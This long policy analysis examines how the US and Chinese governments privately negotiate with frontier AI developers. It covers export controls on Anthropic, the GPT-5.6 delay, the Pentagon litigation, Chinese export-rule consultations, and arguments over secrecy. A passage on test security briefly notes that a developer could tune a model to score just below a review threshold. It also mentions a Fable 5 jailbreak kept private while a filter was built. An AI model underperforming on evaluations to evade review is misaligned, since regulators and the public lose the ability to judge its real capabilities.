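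OpenAI said it did not want government control over early access to become the normal way of releasing models, because the restriction kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It called the arrangement a short-term step and the best route to a wide release within weeks. Altman had told employees much the same in a question-and-answer session, according to The Information.

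That forecast was right. The White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. The restriction was shorter and much less disruptive than Anthropic's, partly because customers did not lose a product they were already using. It also left outsiders less to examine, because there was no letter that could leak or formal decision they could challenge.

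### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over the terms on which the military could use Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic did not allow the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

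Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the talks from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. The company refused on February 26.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had never before put that label on an American business, according to Herrera and Nolan. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

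Both sides made their positions public almost from the start, Anthropic in a statement and Trump and Hegseth on social media. Litigation then brought emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, into the court record, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). After reading the new material, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco said the record had "gotten worse for the government". The appeals court's opinion also revealed the reasons a senior Pentagon official had given in an internal memorandum. No comparable record has emerged for the export-control letter or the GPT-5.6 request.

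Judge Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice, and labelled it a risk without following the required process. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless". She noted that officials were at the time discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, which was hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage its own software. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against some of the agencies.

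The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that the department had appealed in April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. That earlier appeal concerned a temporary order Judge Lin had issued in March.

Anthropic had to fight in a second court because the Pentagon had also used a separate 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers, so a company may show that the government punished it illegally and still be shut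 out of military work.

### The White House meetings of September 2026

Trump met Amodei privately on September 28, three days after the appeals ruling. The White House held a lunch for AI chief executives on September 29. The public result was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the agreement on audits and internal controls. Outsiders cannot tell from it whether Trump and Amodei discussed the Pentagon dispute or the government's access to Mythos.

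### What a company could lose by refusing

The June 2 executive order did not require OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. But if OpenAI had refused, BIS could have sent it the kind of letter it had just sent Anthropic. Kessler came close to saying so in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process, according to S&P Global.

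The closest thing to a test of what happens when a company refuses a government request came on June 12. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, Amodei declined, and the government issued a binding order within hours. Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public, lost its newest product for more than two weeks. It got the product back partly by agreeing to cooperate on the release of future models. Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, but after June 30 it could no longer stop cooperating without risking new export controls.

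A company that relies on government contracts has more to lose, as the Pentagon dispute showed. Suing can help, but it is slow, and few companies would want to rely on a court to save a product launch. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after Anthropic's refusal, although her temporary order gave the company some protection before then. In April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's other designation. It weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the needs of the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

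OpenAI, however, was working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the action against Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain all its cooperation. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, not because it had decided to be tougher in general. The developers also do not oppose government control as such. Rozenshtein noted that, days before the June 12 letter, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a fair and transparent process set out in law.

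Anthropic lost Fable 5 three days after releasing it, even though it had given the government access to the model before launch. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) warned that developers who release a model without the government's approval could face legal and financial retaliation, and that the government might not wait for its own testing period to end.

This also affects what the public hears. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for explanations in case it used export controls against them, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An adviser to major developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". A participating company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it is content with the terms. OpenAI did criticise the process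 openly, but praised the administration's intentions in the same week.

The review is legally voluntary, but that term is misleading for a developer whose model is as capable as Mythos 5, because officials have shown that they can take such a model off the market within a day. A company with a much weaker model probably has little to fear from refusing, but officials are also less likely to ask it to take part.

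## What is known of the Chinese government's talks with AI companies

Chinese officials also deal privately with AI developers, but outsiders hear much less about it. No Chinese developer has explained a dispute with its government as fully as Anthropic did, and no known court case there has made company emails public. Most of the evidence comes from a few press reports that cite unnamed sources and from notices the government chose to publish.

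### The meetings on overseas access

For about a month in the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce led meetings with technology companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Three unnamed people described the talks to Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They said Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the start-up behind the GLM models, were among those present. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. None of the three companies or two government bodies answered Reuters' questions.

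Three sources are a reasonable basis for saying the meetings took place, but some of the proposals rest on only one. Two people described limits on top models, and two said officials were still discussing the scope. Only one person described the two harshest proposals, which were to make leaks of AI technology a national security offence and to restrict who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export rules (商务部, 2026). The rules would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The table compares the draft with what Reuters' sources described in July.

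| Subject of the private meetings | Sources | The October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign access to top models | Two | Companies need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to offer it through a website, an app or a programming interface |
| Limits on more open models | Two | Open-source releases qualify for an automatic licence |
| Limits that might apply only to future models | Two | Technology already in the public domain is exempt |
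| Leaks and theft as a national security offence | One | The announcement contains nothing on this |
| Limits on who may fund AI start-ups | One | The announcement contains no funding rule, but exporters must register if a foreign party takes control of a listed technology |

The draft is milder in several respects than what was reported in July. The companies may have talked officials out of the tougher ideas, or officials may never have been serious about them. AsiaOne's story on the draft, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), mentions the summer meetings but gives no evidence that they led to the draft.

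The ministry confirmed that it had consulted companies privately. In answers to reporters, printed in full in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it said that before publishing the draft, officials had organised assessments by research institutes and industry bodies and listened to the "main companies", which it did not name. It described the later public comment period as a way of hearing opinions from a wider circle.

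Anyone could comment by email, fax or letter until November 15, but commenters had to give their name, employer and contact details. Organisations also had to add their official seal. Some companies probably found it easier to speak in the private round.

One part of the policy took effect on October 16, before the government had considered comments. It required exporters to register certain transfers of the listed technologies in advance, stating the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The announcement does not show what the companies told the ministry. No final version of the catalogue appears to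 have come out by early December.

Parts of the draft address security concerns similar to American ones. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists AI-driven generation of malicious code among the banned exports and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the restricted ones. The ban would also cover core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Two of Reuters' sources had said in July that the authorities were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos and the possibility of Washington using it against China.

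### The September inquiry

In September 2026 the CAC, China's internet regulator, began questioning AI companies about data that might have reached Anthropic, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. On September 10 Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of copying its model Claude by secretly passing their customers' requests to it and collecting its answers. The CAC's inquiry concerned the customers' requests, which could have given an American company sensitive information from Chinese users.

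The regulator summoned all seven companies but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, questioning staff at both. Stan (2026) noted in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that this focus did not match the size of the alleged campaigns. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million of roughly 190 million exchanges, compared with about 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, attributed the focus to the examples that Anthropic's report gave for those two companies.

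Neither company had commented publicly, and the CAC had not decided on a penalty. No outcome was public by early December. The CAC announced its summons of Nvidia in 2025, but it does not appear to have announced these summonses, so the public learned of them only because someone talked to reporters.

The day after the news broke, DeepSeek and Moonshot were due to brief the United Nations Security Council on AI and international security. In *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Zhang (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw the invitation as a sign of China's openness. Zhang did not mention the inquiry.

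### The companies that did not meet American visitors

In July a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such trip in seven years. The delegation met government officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but not several of the large technology companies it wanted to see.

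Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that analysts attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, was more careful, saying that the delegation had failed to get many of the meetings it sought and that this was "itself a data point".

No public evidence shows that officials told the companies to stay away. The companies had their own reasons to be cautious, since the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models at about the same time. Executives could also expect the commission to describe any meeting in its annual report to Congress. Congress's advisers could not get a first-hand account from these companies, but that is weak evidence about what the companies discuss with Beijing.

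### How officials deal with companies, and what they record in public

Chinese officials have several routine ways of dealing with companies, and some leave a much better public record than others.

Nvidia was summoned to a regulatory interview, or yuetan. In this procedure, an official who identifies a problem tells the company why it is being summoned and who should attend. At the meeting, officials explain the problem and usually demand a correction by a deadline. They then check the result and may impose a fine or suspension if they are not satisfied. The CAC's 2015 rules on interviews with online news services require at least two officers and a written record. They allow but do not require the regulator to publish what happened.

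In practice, the CAC publishes selectively. In a July 6, 2026 notice on a campaign against AI abuses, carried by the business news service Yicai, it mentioned interviews as one of the tools Guangdong province had used, but did not name anyone the province had summoned. It named Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies only to describe the steps they had taken to comply.

A second notice, on September 2, was more specific about which products were involved and what the regulator wanted. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that regulators had urged the companies behind four popular assistants, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, to inspect their systems and get better at blocking content harmful to minors. It is not known whether any company objected.

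According to the July notice, more than 6 million items were removed in the first phase of the campaign, but 羊城派 gives a lower figure, 5.61 million, for the whole campaign up to September. The lower figure may cover only the second phase.

"Window guidance" is more informal. The term comes from central banking, where officials tell banks how much to lend, and to whom, without issuing a rule. An official phones a company or calls several in, and explains what the government would like. The company usually goes along because the government also grants its licences and approvals. Nobody has to sign or publish anything, so a leak is often the only public record. In September 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D.

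By contrast, officials have written down most of the procedure for registering generative AI services. Registration applies to services for the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The developer first tests its model against a published technical standard. The 2024 version called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample, and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should decline. The developer then sends its assessment to the provincial internet office, which usually tries the model itself and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing.

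The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass, with the company, province and date for each. The list had 302 entries at the end of 2024. Outsiders can see the pass mark and which services passed, but not a model's score, the changes officials asked for, or the rejected applications. The test mainly covers a model's output, including its political content. It does not measure hacking ability, which determines which models fall under the US framework.

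Officials also invite executives and scholars to symposiums. In January 2025 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke at one where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the draft of his annual report to the legislature. State media covered it the same day. Coverage of these meetings normally shows who came and summarises the leader's remarks at length, but includes little of what the guests said.

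Meetings of experts are sometimes documented more fully. In May 2026 a group of Chinese legal specialists discussed the regulation of open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, which Reuters described. Some participants proposed three tiers, under which developers would only file basic tools with the authorities, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unreleased or within China. The October draft was more lenient on open-source releases, but the journal had made the stricter option public months before the ministry published anything.

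### The 2023 generative AI measures, before and after comment

The best-known AI rules that China has put out for comment are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China released a draft on April 11, 2023 and took comments until May 10. The final text, which differs a good deal from the draft, came out in July and took effect on August 15.

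| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in China | The same, with an express exemption for companies and researchers who do not serve that public |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
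| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful answers | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must act promptly, retrain the model and report the problem, with no fixed period |
| Security assessment | All services for the public | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
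| Users' identity | Providers must collect real identities | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No amount |

Nearly all these changes helped developers. No company could have guaranteed that everything in a training set was true, so under the draft's wording every provider would have been in breach from the first day. The CAC kept the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values", which companies had little chance of changing.

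The final text also added a duty for anyone who takes part in an assessment or inspection to keep confidential any state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they come across. This protects developers, which must explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. It also means that much of what developers tell the regulator will stay private by law.

Public comments may explain the softer wording, but there are other possible explanations. The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders cannot match a change to the person who asked for it. Companies may have made the same points in private. The CAC also wrote the draft alone, whereas seven government bodies issued the final text, including the planning agency and the science and industry ministries, which have more interest in promoting AI than an internet censor does. For an American rule, readers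 could usually use the public docket to narrow down the explanations.

The government also publishes non-binding guidance. On September 14, 2026, it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024. The new version updates the classification of AI risks and recommends technical countermeasures and ways to govern AI, according to Zhang. Despite the similar name, it is a general statement of risks and remedies, not a review procedure like the withheld US framework.

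### Where the legal checks stop

China's freedom-of-information rules, the Open Government Information Regulations, took effect in 2008, and the State Council revised them in 2019. Anyone may request records from an administrative agency without giving a reason. The agency has 20 working days to answer and can extend that by another 20.

The exceptions are wide enough to cover most talks with AI companies. Agencies may not release state secrets, or information whose release could endanger national security, public safety, economic security or social stability. They need a company's consent to release its trade secrets if disclosure would harm it, unless they judge that withholding them would seriously damage the public interest. They may also withhold information about internal matters such as staffing and workflow, as well as records of discussions, working drafts, consultation letters,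 reports to superiors and enforcement files. An agency could probably withhold the minutes of the summer meetings or the notes of a yuetan under one of these exceptions.

The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission, with one staff and two names. The regulations apply to administrative agencies but not to Party organs, so a request to the CAC may fail because the record belongs to the Party side.

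If an agency refuses a request, the requester can ask a higher authority to reconsider or can sue. Requesters sometimes win in Chinese courts, particularly against local governments, but the courts seldom question an agency's claim that something is a state secret.

A developer could also sue over a formal decision such as a fine or a refused licence, but informal pressure would be much harder to challenge. The Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and direct challenges to generally binding rules. A 2018 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court also excludes "administrative guidance" and preparatory steps such as research and consultation. So the courts may treat window guidance as advice, even when the company that received it understood it as an order. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have brought such a case, and a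 company that won one would still need the regulator's approval for its next product.

The press is a weaker check in China than in the United States. News organisations need a state licence, and propaganda officials can tell editors not to cover a story. In 2024 a revised secrecy law added a duty to protect "work secrets", meaning official information that is not classified but could cause harm if disclosed. Someone who describes a private meeting to a reporter therefore takes a serious risk. These restrictions probably help explain why foreign outlets were the first to report both the summer meetings and the September inquiry.

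### Why officials say they consult privately

Chinese officials usually describe private consultation as part of making good rules, not as an exception to open government. In its October answers, the Ministry of Commerce cited its talks with the main companies as evidence that it had considered the state of the industry at home and abroad. It said the result was a narrow set of controls, most of them with specific technical thresholds, so that companies could tell whether the controls applied to them. It also called the revision routine, because the two ministries had adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, and said it was not aimed at any country.

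In 2019 the State Council's general office told agencies to listen fully to companies and trade associations when drafting regulations. It reasoned that rules would suit their purpose better if the people who had to follow them were heard first. It asked agencies to include private and small companies, and to explain themselves when they rejected a widely shared suggestion. It also expected them to publish most drafts for comment. Talking to Alibaba in June and to everyone else in October fits that guidance, but the ministry has not shown whether it spoke to any small companies.

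Officials also invoke Xi Jinping's formula that relations between government and business should be "close" and "clean", meaning that officials should meet entrepreneurs often and help with their difficulties, but neither side should trade favours. The formula does not call for secrecy, but it also gives the public no way to check whether the two sides are trading favours.

Chinese legal scholars defend the regulatory interview differently, often classing it as "flexible enforcement" that lets an official stop a problem early and spares the company a formal penalty. This is attractive in a field where products change faster than legislation. Others worry that officials will use interviews in place of the penalties the law requires, or that a company will be unable to tell a suggestion from an order. American lawyers raised much the same doubts about the White House's "voluntary" review, although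 the Chinese debate began years earlier and mostly concerned other industries.

### The two countries compared

Both governments disclose some meetings and hide others. The White House announced its 2023 meeting with chief executives, and Chinese state media regularly announce symposiums. But neither government volunteered a list of the companies at its most important meetings of 2026. Outside reporting revealed details of the US talks more quickly. Several news organisations named companies at the White House meeting of August 4, while nearly everything known about the Chinese meetings comes from one Reuters story.

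Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own accounts of their dealings with the US government, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai have published nothing comparable about theirs with the Chinese government. Fear of the regulator, secrecy laws or ordinary commercial caution could explain their silence, and outsiders have no good way to tell which. American companies are also cautious, but some have publicly criticised the US government and kept doing business with it.

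China has been more open than the US about its written rules in this case. It published a draft of its export controls and asked for comments, whereas the White House has kept its finished framework from the public. However, the two documents serve different purposes. The Chinese catalogue will bind exporters, and a government can hardly punish companies for breaking rules they have never seen. BIS also normally publishes its general export rules, though it sent the order against Anthropic as a private letter. China's registration of AI services, which also takes place before the public can use a model, is a closer match for the US framework. The technical standard for registration is public, but it tests for different things than the US framework does.

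China's published rules may also cover a smaller share of what the government asks of AI companies. A company that follows every written rule can still get a phone call asking it to do more, and outsiders don't know how often this happens. American officials made a similar request of OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but OpenAI disclosed it.

The reasons for secrecy may differ too. No general rule has required the White House to withhold the framework, and a nonprofit has been able to make it defend its decision to do so in court. In China, the exceptions for discussions and drafts, the Party's role in regulation and the limits on the press all apply before any official considers a particular AI document. An official there may keep a meeting private out of habit, because nothing requires anyone to disclose it.

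## The case for keeping the talks confidential

The White House has never fully explained why it keeps the framework secret. Forlini could not tell whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid input from outside experts, or something else. TechRadar later reported the administration's position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. The other arguments for secrecy come from the executive order, companies and their lawyers, and research on negotiation unrelated to AI. They concern security, commercial secrets, candour and speed.

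### Security

The order classifies the tests that decide which models are covered. A test of hacking ability consists of tasks such as breaking into a copy of a company's network or finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. Publishing the tasks could give attackers a list of unfixed weaknesses. Even the pass mark might interest a foreign intelligence service, because it would suggest which attacks the NSA considers dangerous and perhaps which ones it can detect.

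Publishing the test could also make its results unreliable. Developers train their models on public text, so published questions and answers may end up in the training data and make a model look more capable than it is. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead tune its model to score just below the threshold. The Federal Reserve had a similar worry about its bank stress tests and for years did not publish the full models behind them.

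The worry about gaming is less convincing here, because officials may tell the threshold to developers, the companies best placed to game the test. The concern about attackers and foreign governments is stronger.

Security concerns have already reduced what the public can read. Officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports as they grew more concerned that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities helps defenders decide what to fix first, but attackers can also use it to choose which model to try.

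Security specialists often treat this kind of secrecy as temporary. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one. By the same logic, Anthropic and the government had good reason to keep the details of the Fable 5 jailbreak private while the company built a new filter. They had less reason to do so afterwards.

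### Commercial secrets

A review requires developers to hand over what they normally guard closely, including unreleased models and the names of customers. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, called the order's confidentiality and intellectual property protections "critical" for developers worried about espionage or public records requests. It advised companies to insist on legal and technical assurances before giving the government a model. One of the order's stated aims, according to the Federal Register text, is to protect American intellectual property from theft.

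A competitor that knew what an unreleased model could do, and when it was due, could change its own prices or launch date. A customer list would help that competitor's sales staff. It might also help hackers by showing which banks and utilities have early access to a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The risk from hackers is probably the best reason to keep the trusted partners' names confidential.

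The review is also voluntary, so a developer that does not trust the government with its secrets can legally stay out. On this view, confidentiality makes the public safer, because companies might share less if a records request could expose test results, and officials would then know less about the most dangerous models.

This argument was stronger before June 2026. Since the export controls on Anthropic, any developer of a very capable model has had good reason to cooperate, even if it dislikes the confidentiality terms. But a developer that cooperates out of fear may answer only what it is asked, and evaluators also need to learn of problems they did not think to ask about.

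### Candour, and the theory behind it

The idea that people speak more honestly in private has a long legal history in the United States. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court wrote that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The court accepted that presidents need some confidentiality but still ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes.

Political scientists and economists have worked out more precisely when an audience harms negotiations. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) models a negotiator bargaining for constituents who are unsure whether the negotiator shares their interests. The negotiator knows more than they do about which deals are possible, and cares what they think. If the constituents can watch, the negotiator can easily look loyal by making a tough demand. A loyal negotiator may then reject a good compromise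 for fear of seeming disloyal, and the talks may fail.

When talks are closed, constituents see only the final deal, so the negotiator gains nothing by posturing during the talks. But a disloyal negotiator is also harder to catch. Closed talks therefore suit constituents who mostly trust their negotiator better than those who suspect the negotiator is working for someone else. Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over opening parliaments to the public and in a more recent dispute over the European Union's Council of Ministers.

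Fingleton and Raith reach a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, but in their model constituents are unsure how well their negotiator can judge what the other side will accept. When constituents can watch the talks, less skilled negotiators bargain too aggressively to hide their weakness.

Anthropic's two disputes with the government fit this pattern to some extent. In the Pentagon dispute, both sides took public positions almost from the start, and they were still in court seven months later. The export-control dispute went through private meetings and letters, and ended in 18 days. But Anthropic's newest product was off the market during the second dispute, which gave the company a strong reason to settle whether or not the talks were private.

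Requiring open meetings may also move the real discussion elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of EU Council negotiations from 1990 to 2019, argues that when formal meetings become more public, negotiators take sensitive subjects to informal settings. A phone call from David Sacks to Trump seems to have stopped the May draft of the executive order, and no rule about open meetings would have covered that call.

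Private talks can harm people who take no part in them, even when they help the participants agree. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, accepts that governments are more likely to settle in private but argues that privacy lets them make deals at other countries' expense. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, a laboratory experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, found that competing participants used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When the researchers made all messages public, participants competed less and the outcomes were more equal. Frontier developers also compete with each other, and many companies with an interest in the framework took no part in the talks.

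In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) looks at a single expert who makes a decision on someone else's behalf. Prat argues that it is useful for the public to see how the decision turned out, but that letting the public also see what the expert decided can lead the expert to ignore what they know and do whatever a clever person would be expected to do.

Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it applies equally to an official who must decide whether a new model is dangerous. Suppose half of all models are dangerous. Half of officials are able and half are ordinary, and nobody, including the official, knows which kind an official is. Ordinary officials do no better than a coin toss. Able officials always recognise a dangerous model, but when a model is harmless, they too can only guess.

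Officials who follow their own judgment will correctly assess three-quarters of the dangerous models, because the able half of officials always get these right and the ordinary half get them right half the time. They will correctly assess half of the harmless models, so overall they are right five times out of eight. If the public learns only whether a decision was right, officials look most able by being right, so they follow their own judgment.

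Now suppose the public also sees which way the official decided, and expects officials to follow their judgment. The table shows the probability the public would then assign to the official being able, if it had started at 50%.

| Official's decision | Model turns out dangerous | Model turns out harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 67% | 50% |
| "Harmless" | 0% | 50% |

Answering "dangerous" never makes an official look worse and may make them look much better, so even an official who privately thinks the model is harmless will call it dangerous. Once all officials give the same answer whatever they believe, they are right only half the time, and the public can no longer tell which officials are competent.

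The result depends on the numbers. If able officials could also recognise at least three-quarters of the harmless models, they would have enough reason to give their honest view. Publishing their decisions would then help the public judge the officials, without doing harm. Prat also assumes that officials care only about their reputation and that nobody can tie their pay to results. The officials in Prat's analysis have no reason to favour a particular company, so it can't show whether secrecy would hide favouritism.

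Prat also considers cases where results are hard to see. This is often true of pre-release review, where a successful review may leave nothing to notice. Experts are then more tempted to conform, because their mistakes may never come to light. That supports keeping officials' deliberations private, but it also makes any evidence about results more valuable. The White House has kept the deliberations private and also paused CAISI's reports, which were one of the few ways outsiders could check a developer's claims against a government test.

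### Speed

Public comment on a proposed rule often takes 30 to 60 days, and the agency starts revising its draft only after that. New models come out faster than this. A public proceeding on GPT-5.6 would probably have started after OpenAI's 13-day limited preview had ended.

Companies care about speed because a delay can lose them customers. Just before the August 4 meeting, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for defined criteria, timelines and a process that would let developers release models "safely and quickly", according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Private talks can also adapt to a single model, whereas a general rule written in June might not suit a model released in September.

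But a government can act quickly and still publish its rules, as China's Ministry of Commerce did in October with its registration requirement for exporters. American agencies can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments.

### Which kinds of secrecy the arguments support

The four arguments mostly support hiding what people said at a meeting, not the meeting itself or the rule that came out of it.

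| Argument | The meeting | The discussion | The finished rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Rarely, for example while a serious flaw has no fix | Yes, on flaws, test tasks and what the government can detect | Only the threshold and the test details |
| Commercial secrets | For a short time, if the meeting would reveal an unannounced model | Yes, on models, customers and launch plans | Only details about particular companies |
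| Candour | No | Yes, at least until officials have decided | No |
| Speed | No | Officials can talk without a public hearing, but could publish a summary later | No |

The candour argument is weakest as a reason to withhold a finished rule. In the bargaining models, "closed doors" means that constituents see the deal but not the talks. The title of Fingleton and Raith's paper makes the same point by reworking Woodrow Wilson's call for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Even the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in secret in 1787 published the text before the states voted on it. In a passage that Prat cites, one delegate, George Mason, defended the secrecy as a precaution against misunderstandings until the work was complete.

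Prat also notes that freedom-of-information laws in more than 30 countries allow officials some secrecy while they are still deciding. In Sweden, which has the oldest such law, people have no right to information about a decision until the government carries it out. The White House is well past that stage, since officials have been clearing trusted partners since June and finished the framework in July.

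Security is the most serious reason to withhold the framework's text, which may contain details that would help an attacker, though outsiders cannot check whether it does. The order does not classify the framework, but according to Bot Mutiny, ONCD's October letter cited the FOIA exemption for classified information, among others, to withhold it.

Even so, sensitive details in a document do not usually justify hiding all of it. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret, and cryptographers generally follow this principle. In the model review, the threshold and test tasks are like the key. An attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing which office a developer should contact, how long the partners' early access lasts, or how a company can dispute a decision.

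Protecting trade secrets does not require keeping the rules secret either. The US Food and Drug Administration protects trade secrets in drug companies' applications while publishing the rules for applying. China publishes the standard that AI services must meet for registration, but not each model's score. The White House could likewise publish the framework and keep company names and model details in separate files.

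Officials might still worry that publication would make the framework harder to change, because critics would treat every revision as a retreat. This is a real political risk, but officials could reduce it by publishing numbered versions and saying from the start that they expected to make revisions. They also cannot revise the framework entirely in private, because participating companies need to know about changes.

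### Whether enough is already public

Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that the public already knows a good deal. Leading developers publish long safety reports, often called system cards, when they release major models. These describe the dangerous abilities the developer tested for and the safeguards it added. Officials also brief reporters, who find out more on their own. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported the exemption for open models early on the morning after the August 4 meeting.

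The safety reports are useful, but they mostly concern the model, and the company decides what to include. They do not explain how officials choose trusted partners or what happens if officials object to a release. OpenAI disclosed that the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6, but it did not publish the request. Before the pause, CAISI's reports gave readers a second assessment of some models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", without evidence they can verify.

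The official briefings have contained very little. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that after the August 4 meeting the White House announced no agreements and did not explain how it would evaluate models. Leaks have filled some of the gaps, but nobody outside the process can check them against the text, and a company can hardly plan a product around an anonymous source's summary.

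More than ten weeks after officials finished the framework, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials could probably answer all three questions without revealing a test task, a pass mark or a customer's name.

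## The case against rules that only participants can read

On September 9, 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules for AI, organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Public Citizen, the Center for American Progress, and two groups that usually oppose regulation of business, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute.

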